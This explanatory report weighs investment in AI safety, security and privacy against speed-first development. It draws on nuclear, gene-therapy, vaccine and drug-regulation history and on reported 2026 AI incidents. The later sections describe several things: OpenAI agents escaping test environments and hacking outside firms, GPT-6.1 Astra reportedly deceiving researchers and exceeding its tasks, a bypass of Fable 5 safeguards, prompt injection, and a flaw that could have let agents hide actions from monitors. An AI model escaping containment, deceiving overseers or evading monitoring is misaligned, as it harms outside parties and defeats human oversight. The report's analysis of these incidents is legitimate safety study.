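# Does access to AI's long-term benefits depend on investing in safety, security and privacy now, or on moving fast?

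## What does the claim say, and what do speed-first strategies say against it?

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and solving open problems in mathematics. Their makers and many governments expect them to bring benefits that last for decades or longer, such as cured diseases, longer lives and sustained economic growth. Some people hold that these long-term benefits depend on investing in safety, security and privacy now. Others favour a speed-first strategy, which means developing and releasing AI as fast as possible and dealing with harms as they appear.

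The disagreement became a public quarrel in the second half of 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that take actions by themselves) hacked outside companies that nobody had asked them to attack. More than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories then signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", as Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The latest in early December was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

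### Safety, security and privacy

Safety concerns whether an AI system hurts people by mistake, by pursuing an aim nobody gave it, or by helping a user who means harm. One small example from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is Tessa, a chatbot for people seeking help with eating disorders. The American charity that ran it, the National Eating Disorders Association, had to shut it down after it gave users dangerous advice. Much technical safety work goes into alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

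Security concerns what outsiders can do to the system. They may steal a trained model by copying its weights, the numbers that make it up. They may also hijack a system without stealing anything. In a "prompt injection", an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them against its owner's wishes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists defences against prompt injection among the urgent work on agents. Weight theft isn't a concern for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. But according to the same agenda, users can remove such a model's safeguards fairly easily, and nobody can take the release back.

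Privacy concerns people's say over who collects, learns from or reveals the information about them that goes into the system. Some people now have an AI review their conversations on dates and tell them what they did wrong. thezvi defends the wish to improve, but treats recording a date without the other person's permission as a separate problem.

These aims can overlap, as in the July hacking, which was a safety failure at OpenAI and a security failure at the companies its agents broke into. They can also conflict. The Singapore agenda includes monitoring during use to find users who may be vulnerable, which could protect someone in a crisis, but only if a person or program reads what that user wrote. Evidence that investing in safety helps secure AI's long-term benefits is therefore not evidence that investing in privacy does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,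 2026), the broadest survey of the science, leaves privacy entirely to other assessments.

### Having the benefits and losing them

For people to have long-term access to a benefit of AI, it has to exist, they have to be free and willing to use it, and it has to remain available. Tessa existed and had users, but they lost access when the charity withdrew it.

The gravest way to lose AI's long-term benefits is an irreversible disaster. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Writers often express it as a hazard rate, the chance per month or year that a disaster (or, in models of mortality, a death) happens, given that it has not happened yet. Nobody can measure this rate for AI, so estimates rest on opinion. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw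 at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey shows that the worry is common in the field, but it is a poor basis for choosing between estimates of 2% and 20%.

Bans and distrust can also keep people from benefits that already exist. Townhall mentions a September poll in which most Americans favoured an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, and another in which 63% believed the technology could destroy humanity. This distrust has not kept people away from chatbots. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more at the start of 2026. But if worried voters secured a ban, it would also apply to people who are happy to use AI.

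The benefits could also exist but belong to others, if a thief copies the weights or a company or government uses AI to hold power over everybody else. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay written after the 2024 Seoul AI summit, Bengio argues that even if engineers knew how to control a superintelligence, the world would still lack institutions to stop its owners from abusing it.

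### Three readings of the claim

The strong reading of the claim is that AI will bring no lasting benefits without investment in safety, security and privacy now. The moderate reading is that this investment makes the benefits more likely or larger. The commercial reading is that buyers and regulators reject products they distrust, so a developer that wants its product used has to make it trustworthy.

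The strong reading looks false for today's AI. Hospitals, laboratories and schools already use these systems to good effect, as the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges, even though nobody has solved alignment. Defenders of the strong reading therefore have to rely on the word "lasting" and argue that the benefits would not last if future systems caused human extinction. Someone who thinks that careless development of superintelligence almost certainly ends in disaster should accept the strong reading. Someone who puts the chance at 10% is left with the moderate reading, because on that estimate there is a 90% chance that the benefits would arrive anyway.

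Most official documents support the moderate reading. Bengio and colleagues write that risks need effective management if AI is to reach its "full potential", which implies that AI could still bring some benefits without such management. They add that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption, which is the commercial reading.

The commercial reading of the claim can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely. The Singapore agenda calls reliability and security concerns "leading bottlenecks to adoption" of agents, and on that view a developer who fixes them helps its own sales. But customers pay for a product that works for them, much less for the protection of strangers, and nothing on behalf of people who are not yet born. Bengio describes the largest AI risks as an externality, meaning that the harm falls on everyone while the profit goes to the firm, and compares them with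 the climate damage from fossil fuels. A company can therefore have a strong commercial reason to stop its agent from deleting a client's files and hardly any to spend a year reducing the odds of an engineered pandemic.

### The case for speed

The case against all this begins with the harm done by waiting. People die every year of diseases that a later technology will cure, and growth that starts late compounds from a lower base. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, since without it everyone alive dies anyway. The post also argues that a pause would not stay short, because AI progress currently depends on a surge of investment, investors take fright easily, and lost momentum is hard to regain. A pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long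 period with little money in which only the slow improvement of computer chips advances the field.

Bengio answers the simpler version. He argues that doubling life expectancy isn't worth a risk of everyone dying, so it may be better to cure cancer a bit later and spend the time on controlling AI. This assumes that the delay would be short, which wolajacy denies. A reversible slowdown would lose a few years of benefits, but one that ends in a collapse of funding could lose decades of them.

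Another reply does not depend on how investors behave. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that halting the development of more powerful models would leave the current ones running, and that science and medicine have barely begun to use them. Only the benefits that need a stronger model would have to wait, though for cancer or ageing those may be a large share.

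Advocates of speed also argue that rivals will not wait. Rodriguez explains that a company that holds back for a week gives its competitors a week to win over customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to go first even if all would prefer a slower race. The stakes are higher between countries. In September, President Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins", and added that winning would itself help to deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The argument about rivals can persuade people who care a great deal about safety, because if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the same risks remain but are managed less carefully.

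The remaining argument for speed is that developers learn safety by deploying, because engineers find most faults, and can fix them, once a product is in use. Laboratory tests have become a weaker substitute. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They also warn that policymakers who act too early can entrench ineffective measures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now advocates slowing down, but even he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

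Learning from mistakes works when the mistakes are survivable and reversible. A charity can withdraw a chatbot and replace it with a better one, but a developer can't take back model weights once they are published. When tests can't establish whether a model is safe, that is as much a reason for caution as for speed. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Whether releasing it was a reasonable way to find out depends on how much harm it could have done at worst.

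### Who holds which view in late 2026

Those who want a stop are closest to the strong reading. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that keeping the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence. Supporters of a stop disagree about tactics. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign for companies and countries to stop alone while others race. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi responds that people who may be building something lethal should stop.

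Amodei holds the moderate view. He wants slower progress and legislation, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Townhall, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed his first essay within days. The commercial reading comes mainly from officials and standard-setters, such as the contributors to the Singapore agenda and the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, Narayan writes that a shared understanding of AI will "build trust, enable adoption".

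Trump is the most powerful person who holds the speed-first view. Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan* quotes him as promising never to "stifle" AI and predicting that the race with China will probably have no second place. But he has conceded that some regulation is needed, and he brought the developers to the White House to sign an accord under which they admit outside evaluators. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and now runs an AI company, says he is not worried. His view removes the main reason for slowing down but does not give a reason to move fast.

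Some people reject the choice between safety and speed. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, defends pacing by arguing that "smooth AI is fast AI". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants most computing power to go to serving people and less to AI self-improvement, and Townhall wants every frontier developer to commit at least 75% of its computing power to serving people. Their proposal would move quickly on cures but slowly on recursive self-improvement.

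### Counting both sides in one sum

A simple product puts the arguments of both camps into the same terms:

Expected benefit = P × A × V

P is the chance of avoiding irreversible loss. A is the share of the benefits that people are allowed to use and do use. V is the value of the benefits, which falls with delay. Disaster lowers P, while bans and distrust lower A. Theft or capture lowers P if the new owner can shut everyone else out for good, and lowers A if the exclusion is partial or temporary. The strong reading of the claim is that P or A is close to zero without investment in safety, security and privacy. The commercial reading is that this investment helps only by raising A. Speed-first advocates answer that V falls quickly, or that the investment does little to raise P.

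Suppose that safety work raises P from 0.90 to 0.92 and leaves A alone. The expected benefit rises by a factor of 0.92/0.90, or 2.2%. Now suppose that the work takes time and that V falls by a fraction d for each year of delay. After t years V has shrunk to (1 − d)^t of its original size, and the delay has used up the whole gain when

t = ln(0.92/0.90) / −ln(1 − d)

The same safety work justifies a delay, t, of about 2.2 years if d is 1% a year, but only 0.43 years, or roughly five months, if d is 5%. The justified delay therefore depends heavily on d. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

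Two points of extra safety are also worth more when the world is more dangerous. Raising P from 0.50 to 0.52 is a 4% gain, which offsets almost four years of delay at 1% a year. At a hazard rate of 1%, meaning a 1% chance of disaster each year, P is about 0.90 over ten years. Raising it to 0.92 requires cutting the yearly chance to about 0.83%. How much research that takes depends on safety productivity, the amount by which a given quantity of safety research lowers the risk of disaster. If productivity is low, P hardly rises and the research offsets little of the loss from delay.

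The size of d depends partly on ethics. The impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who may ever live. One year is a tiny part of that very long future, so V falls slowly. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. V falls faster on this view because some of them die each year before the cures arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases a 2026 paper on the person-affecting view.

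The product makes two simplifications, which bias the result in opposite directions. The first understates the case for safety by scoring a disaster as zero, as if only the benefits of AI were lost, although the people who died would also lose the lives they already had. The second is to treat P as independent of delay, whereas the argument about rivals is that P depends on it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, so the 2.2 years in the example are about four times the American lead. On the same analysis, Chinese laboratories would not close that gap month for month, because much of their progress comes from American models; without a leader to follow, they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

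## Did accidents cost earlier technologies their benefits?

Nuclear power, gene therapy and, in the Philippines, vaccination all suffered setbacks after an accident or a safety scare, and researchers have tried to measure what people lost as a result. Cars and the internet, however, spread across the world while they were still unsafe. An accident can cause harm both directly and through the reaction to it, meaning public fear, withdrawn investment and new regulation. If the accident itself did most of the damage, the remedy is to prevent accidents, but if the reaction did, calmer voters and regulators could have saved the benefits even after the accident.

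### Nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, melted down and released radioactive material for about nine days. The emergency response and clean-up involved more than 500,000 people and cost an estimated $68 billion. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, argue that the world then lost far more because democracies almost stopped building reactors. They compared how fast the number of operating reactors grew before and after the accident in 34 countries that have built nuclear plants. Growth was lower afterwards by about 0.3 reactors per country per year, which adds up to 389 fewer reactors over 38 years.

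Satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 show that airborne particles over the nearest city fell by more than 15% after a nuclear plant began operating. Using standard estimates of how such particles shorten lives, Makarin and colleagues calculate that each additional plant saves about 816,000 years of life, so the plants that were never built would have saved about 318 million.

They warn readers not to take that figure literally, and there are good reasons not to. The count of missing reactors comes from comparing the years before and after 1986, so it attributes the whole slowdown to Chernobyl, even if later events contributed. The calculation also counts reactors in one step and whole plants in the next, although many plants have several reactors. American regulators take six to seven years to approve a plant, and construction takes even longer, so decisions made before the accident must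 explain most of the American reactors that failed to open in the late 1980s.

A rival explanation in the United States is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age*, it fuelled protests and brought closer scrutiny of the industry. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) instead attributes the end of American reactor construction to Chernobyl, and the number of American reactors did keep rising steeply after 1979. But reactors already under construction would have kept opening for years anyway, so the rise is weak evidence that utilities still wanted new ones.

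Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 National Research Council study, which found that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra early deaths a year. This comparison doesn't depend on how many reactors were never built, so the direction of the health effect is fairly certain even if the 318 million figure is not.

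Makarin and colleagues have better evidence on who pushed for policy changes after Chernobyl. Campaign money from fossil-fuel companies was correlated with anti-nuclear votes in Congress only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to give more speeches against nuclear power, while those sponsored by other unions did not. Utilities also kept old reactors running past their planned retirement to meet demand. Old reactors have more accidents, so fear of another Chernobyl probably made the existing fleet more dangerous.

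The evidence from Fukushima is easier to interpret because the reactors already existed and governments switched them off. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear power stations and replaced their output with fossil fuels. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that electricity prices rose, people used less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather. Projections put the eventual deaths from radiation at 130, and the evacuation killed an estimated 1,232 people. Neidell and colleagues calculate that deaths from higher electricity prices would probably exceed the accident's death toll within four years, if their results hold for the whole country. The evacuation was also part of the reaction to the accident, though without it more people would have been exposed to radiation.

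Germany responded to the same accident by shutting more than half of its nuclear capacity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They applied a machine-learning model to hourly power plant records to estimate which plants would have run had the reactors stayed open. Coal plants and imports filled most of the gap. An earlier version of the study put the cost at about $12 billion a year, and World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reported its estimate of some 1,100 extra deaths annually. The difference between versions shows how sensitive such estimates are to method. Even so, the researchers conclude in the published paper that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident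 considerably to think the shutdown worth its cost.

In Japan and Germany, the response to the Fukushima accident very likely caused more deaths than the radiation did. The loss of nuclear power has also persisted. Japan has restarted some reactors, but Germany closed its last ones in 2023, and the democracies have never again built reactors as fast as they did in the early 1980s.

The history of nuclear power is a warning against unsafe reactors as well as against overregulation, the lesson advocates of speed often draw from it. Operator negligence and serious design flaws caused the meltdown at Chernobyl. If the accident caused even a small part of the later slowdown in nuclear power, a better reactor design in Ukraine would have saved lives even in countries that received hardly any fallout. Developers can't choose how the public will react to a disaster, so they should account for the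 likely reaction when deciding how much to spend on preventing one.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, often using a modified virus as the carrier. Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died on 17 September 1999 after reacting to such a virus in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the magazine Distillations, the researchers had not told him that earlier patients had suffered side effects or that high doses of a similar virus had killed two laboratory monkeys. The director of the institute that ran the trial also had a stake in the company that owned the technology. Halim reported at the time, in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, had suspended all eight of the institute's gene therapy trials in January 2000. Then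 children who had apparently been cured of a severe immune disease by a similar approach developed cancer, and the FDA halted several more trials in 2002.

*Progress and setbacks* (Kapoor and Klueter, 2020) measured the effect on research by counting patents, which track research spending closely in the drug industry. It compared each organisation's rate of gene therapy patenting in 2003–2005 with its rate in 1998–2002, using a statistical model that allows for lasting differences between organisations. The rate fell by 11%. This may understate the damage, because the setbacks happened during the earlier period.

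Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* describes public and private funding drying up, which suggests a bigger setback than an 11% fall. The difference is partly because the 11% is an average of rises and falls. Based on the coefficients that Kapoor and Klueter report, patenting rose by about 15% at universities and other public research organisations, but fell by about 23% at established drug companies and 29% at biotechnology start-ups. Companies do most of the work of turning a discovery into a treatment, so patients could have waited much longer even though research as a whole shrank only a little.

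The same study is relevant to the first section's argument that a pause in AI would frighten investors away. Gene therapy patenting fell by a quarter in countries where capital moves most freely, but rose slightly in countries with more restrictions. Publicly traded companies also cut back more than privately financed ones. AI depends heavily on mobile private capital, so it is reasonable to fear a sudden withdrawal. But an accident triggered the withdrawal from gene therapy, so the risk of losing investors is as much a reason to avoid accidents as to avoid pauses.

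It is hard to say how much of the delay was an overreaction. The viruses were dangerous, and researchers would have had to find safer carriers anyway. WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still* includes the complaint that the extra paperwork made trials more expensive and delayed the benefits, but it doesn't quantify either effect. Setbacks without a scandal can also damage research more than those with one. Monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, mostly failed in trials around 1990 because they didn't work well enough, and patenting fell to 0.76 of its earlier rate, a steeper drop than in gene therapy.

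Antibody drugs and gene therapy both recovered. Regulators in America and Europe approved a successful antibody in 1994, and such drugs later became some of the world's best-selling medicines. European regulators first recommended a gene therapy for approval in 2012, and the FDA has since approved a treatment for a rare inherited form of blindness. In *Estimating the Financial Impact of Gene Therapy in the US*, Wong, Li and colleagues counted 109 late-stage trials under way. The field regained its benefits after roughly a decade, too late for people who had died of treatable diseases in the meantime.

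### Vaccine confidence in the Philippines

Distrust of one vaccine can spread to others, as it did in the Philippines. In November 2017 the drug company Sanofi announced that its dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, could make a later infection more severe in people who had never had dengue before vaccination. The government had already given the vaccine to hundreds of thousands of schoolchildren. Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo (2018), in *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare*, compared answers to questions about vaccines in general from a 2015 survey and a 2018 survey of 1,500 people. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% to 21%, as Medical Xpress (2018) reported, and the share who strongly agreed that they are effective fell from 82% to 22%.

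Two surveys in one country can't prove that Dengvaxia caused the whole fall, and some people may only have moved from strong to mild agreement. But other evidence is consistent with Dengvaxia having played a part. Some parents in Zamboanga City refused even deworming treatment for their children because of the scare, according to a timeline by Ong Lim (2021). Fortune reported that already dangerously low vaccination rates fell further and that outbreaks of measles and polio followed.

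Dengvaxia's risk was real, but politics made the damage much worse. VOA reported that most countries using the vaccine just updated their guidelines and labels. In the Philippines, a new government blamed the previous one, and officials carried out public autopsies of vaccinated children. An expert panel found no direct link between the deaths and the vaccine, but by then public fear had spread to other medicines. The programme could have prevented this by testing children for earlier infections or waiting for longer trials, which would have left politicians much less to exploit.

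The loss of confidence was not entirely permanent. By 2023 more than 70 million Filipinos had completed a course of Covid-19 vaccine, despite the low confidence found in the 2018 survey. The spillover still matters for AI, because a developer that invests heavily in safety can lose customers after a careless competitor's accident, as a robotaxi company might after a rival's crash. This weakens each company's incentive to be careful and strengthens the case for rules that bind all of them.

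### Cars and the early internet

Cars are the best historical case for moving fast. In the early 1920s, about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the mid-1960s the figure was between 5 and 6, and it is now a little over 1. Congress passed the first federal law on vehicle safety standards only in 1966. By then, better roads, licensing, experience and medical care had already made driving much safer, and people had enjoyed the benefits of cars throughout.

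By 1966, about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, and known technology could have prevented some of those deaths. Learning by deployment had produced the modern three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959, but most Americans did not wear one until states began to require it in the 1980s. Cars count against the strong reading of the claim, that lasting benefits need early investment in safety. They fit the moderate reading quite well, because earlier investment would have left more people alive to enjoy the benefits.

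The early internet had its own accident in November 1988, when a student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers then online. The American government funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies, but nobody shut the network down, and it kept growing. Most web pages still travelled unencrypted until about 2017, so anyone on the route could read them.

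A slower and more secure design for the internet might have lost to a simpler one, and the web would have arrived later. But engineers still haven't fixed all of the original weaknesses. It is still easy to forge the sender of an email on a badly configured system, and criminals use this for fraud every day. The internet kept its benefits because its early failures mostly did little damage and because users could install fixes later. None of the cases here, including the internet, isolates the effect of privacy. Studies of health records are a better test of that.

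### The cost of caution: drug approval and Golden Rice

The classic argument that safety rules can cause deaths comes from drug regulation. Around 1960, doctors in many countries gave pregnant women thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The FDA kept it off the American market because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, asked for better evidence. In 1962 Congress went further and required companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it.

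In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the pattern of earlier years to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and compared that with the actual number, which fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He found little evidence that the law had kept out a larger share of useless drugs than doctors and patients would have rejected on their own. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions. Other economists called the delay in new drugs reaching American patients the "drug lag".

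Peltzman's critics reply that new drugs also became scarcer in countries without the new law, because chemists were using up the easier discoveries of the post-war years. His method doesn't separate the effect of the law from this one well. The argument about incentives is harder to dismiss. A regulator who approves a dangerous drug faces angry families and a hearing in Congress, but the people who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it could have saved them. Regulators therefore have a reason to be slower than patients would want.

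From 1992, American drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster, with the same standard of evidence. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from quicker access to drugs, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. This finding supports spending more on safety testing so that it takes less time, but it doesn't directly support skipping it.

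Golden Rice is a stronger example because its benefits were delayed without any accident. Scientists modified this rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries. The first version dates from 2000, but environmental groups opposed it and approval took two decades. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay.

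That estimate assumes that the rice was ready to plant in the early 2000s and that families would have eaten it. Stone and Glover (2016) dispute the first assumption in *Disembedding Grain*. They argue that Golden Rice was delayed because breeders were still struggling to match the yields of the varieties farmers already grew, not because of protesters or regulators. If they are right, caution caused little of the loss in the years the estimate covers. The case for blaming caution has grown stronger since then, because the Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021 and a court there revoked the permit in 2024 on precautionary grounds.

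### Which cases people remember

Chernobyl and the Gelsinger case come up in debates about AI because a loss of benefits followed, while accidents without such a loss are mostly forgotten, so the famous failures are not a random sample. Kapoor and Klueter describe a less famous accident from 2006, when six volunteers suffered multiple organ failure after receiving an experimental antibody from the start-up TeGenero. Press coverage of antibodies turned very negative that year but recovered almost at once, because people blamed the company's preparations rather than the technology. Kapoor and Klueter also note that many technologies, including biogas and the machines that print computer chips, succeeded after serious setbacks.

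Successes are a biased sample too. Cars and the internet are familiar because they survived their early dangers. Technologies that people abandoned after an early accident, before anyone saw their benefits, are missing from the sample. Accidents that careful engineers prevented are also missing from the record. A fair estimate of how often accidents cost a technology its benefits would need a list of all serious accidents, including those that didn't set the technology back, and none of the studies above has one. The cases can show how such a loss happens, but not how likely it is for AI.

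### Recovery after an accident

People were able to recover from all of these accidents. Engineers upgraded the other reactors of the Chernobyl design, and gene therapists found safer ways to deliver genes. In the product from the first section, the accidents and the reactions to them lowered A, the share of the benefits that people could use, and delay lowered V, the value of those benefits. None of them noticeably changed P, the chance of avoiding irreversible loss. Those who want more safety work on AI argue that the comparison fails here, because if a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be nobody left to apply the lesson. The good record of learning from accidents is weak evidence that people would recover from such an escape, since any technology that had killed everyone would be missing from the record.

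Advocates of speed also worry about irreversible losses, but different ones. They fear that a rival could gain a permanent lead, or that a ban after a frightening but survivable accident could last for generations. Nuclear power gives some support to the fear of a long ban, since its slowdown has lasted forty years. Gene therapy gives less, because companies returned once the technique worked. A later generation could still lift a ban on AI and resume development, which would be impossible after human extinction.

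## Have safety failures kept AI's benefits from users so far?

AI systems had accidents in 2026, and people who wanted the most capable models sometimes lost access or had to wait. The waits for whole models lasted weeks, but limits on some cybersecurity work have been in place since September. Robotaxis have a longer record. One company lost its business after a crash, while its main rival kept growing.

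### The incidents and what they held up

In June, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, and used it to find weaknesses in software, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. The same month, OpenAI learned that its models had reached the public internet during a test that an outside firm, Irregular, believed to be offline. In September, one of OpenAI's research models got limited internet access through a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

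Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites reports that GPT-6.1 Astra ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in tests before anyone outside the company could use it.

| What the developer held back | Dates and length | Reason | What users went without | Position since October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
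| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July, 19 days | American export order after the Amazon finding | Anthropic's best public model; older ones stayed available | Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November |
| OpenAI's training, first pause | Two weeks, announced on 18 August; the largest run waited until 28 August | The July hack, and signs of dangerous skill in Astra | Nothing already on sale | Training continues under stricter controls |
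| GPT-6 Astra, the whole model | A few weeks from 7 August | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | OpenAI's new flagship | GPT-6.2 Astra has succeeded it |
| GPT-6 Astra, advanced cyber features | Since the September release | "Critical" rating | Help with some legitimate security work | Limits continue in GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI's training, second pause | 11 days, to 1 October | The September internet access | Nothing already on sale | Training resumed without internet access |
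| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled it in late September | Poor results in internal tests | An upgrade due in October | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with its strongest safeguards yet, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before. Three days later the American government ordered it to keep all foreign nationals from using the model. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. It also switched off Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a few trusted partners had been using to defend computer systems.

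Anthropic tried the Amazon researchers' technique on weaker models, including some from competitors, and found the same flaws, though the company has an obvious interest in that result. The government lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the government's testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

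If Anthropic is right about how little the bypass revealed, the reaction harmed users far more than the lapse did, much as the reaction to Fukushima did more harm in Japan than the accident. Heavy spending on safeguards had not protected users' access. Anthropic partly blames the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. With such a scale, a government might have let Fable 5 keep running while Anthropic fixed the problem.

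The fix still limits users' access to the newer model, because the new filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those instead. The suspension could also happen again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce". Anthropic has since promised government evaluators earlier access to its most powerful models, which should make another surprise order less likely.

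### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI responded to the July hack by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models. In this stage of training, a program rewards the model for good results. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring its models at work is a permanent expense, and OpenAI estimates that the monitoring systems need about a fifth as much computing power as the work they monitor.

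The second pause was shorter, at 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Neither pause took away a model that customers were already using, but both presumably delayed later models.

The two pauses lasted a combined 25 days. They probably delayed AI's future benefits by less than that, because other developers kept working. Even if they delayed all the benefits by the full 25 days, this would reduce V, the value of the benefits, by about 0.35%, assuming V falls by 5% for each year of delay. Raising P, the chance of avoiding irreversible loss, from 0.90 to just over 0.903 would make up for that.

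Nobody can measure whether the pauses raised P by that much, but OpenAI used the second one to find faults. It set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. Engineers then closed those routes. The exercise also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a tool that popular web software uses to compress data. Brotli's developers had corrected the code in February, before anyone knew that the flaw was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. They have now released one, which also protects people who have never used an OpenAI product.

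Evidence from outside OpenAI is less reassuring. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate the safety of AI systems, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by late October.

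### The restricted and cancelled Astra models

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. Under the company's safety rules, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay. The model came out in September, but the exact length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not set a public release date.

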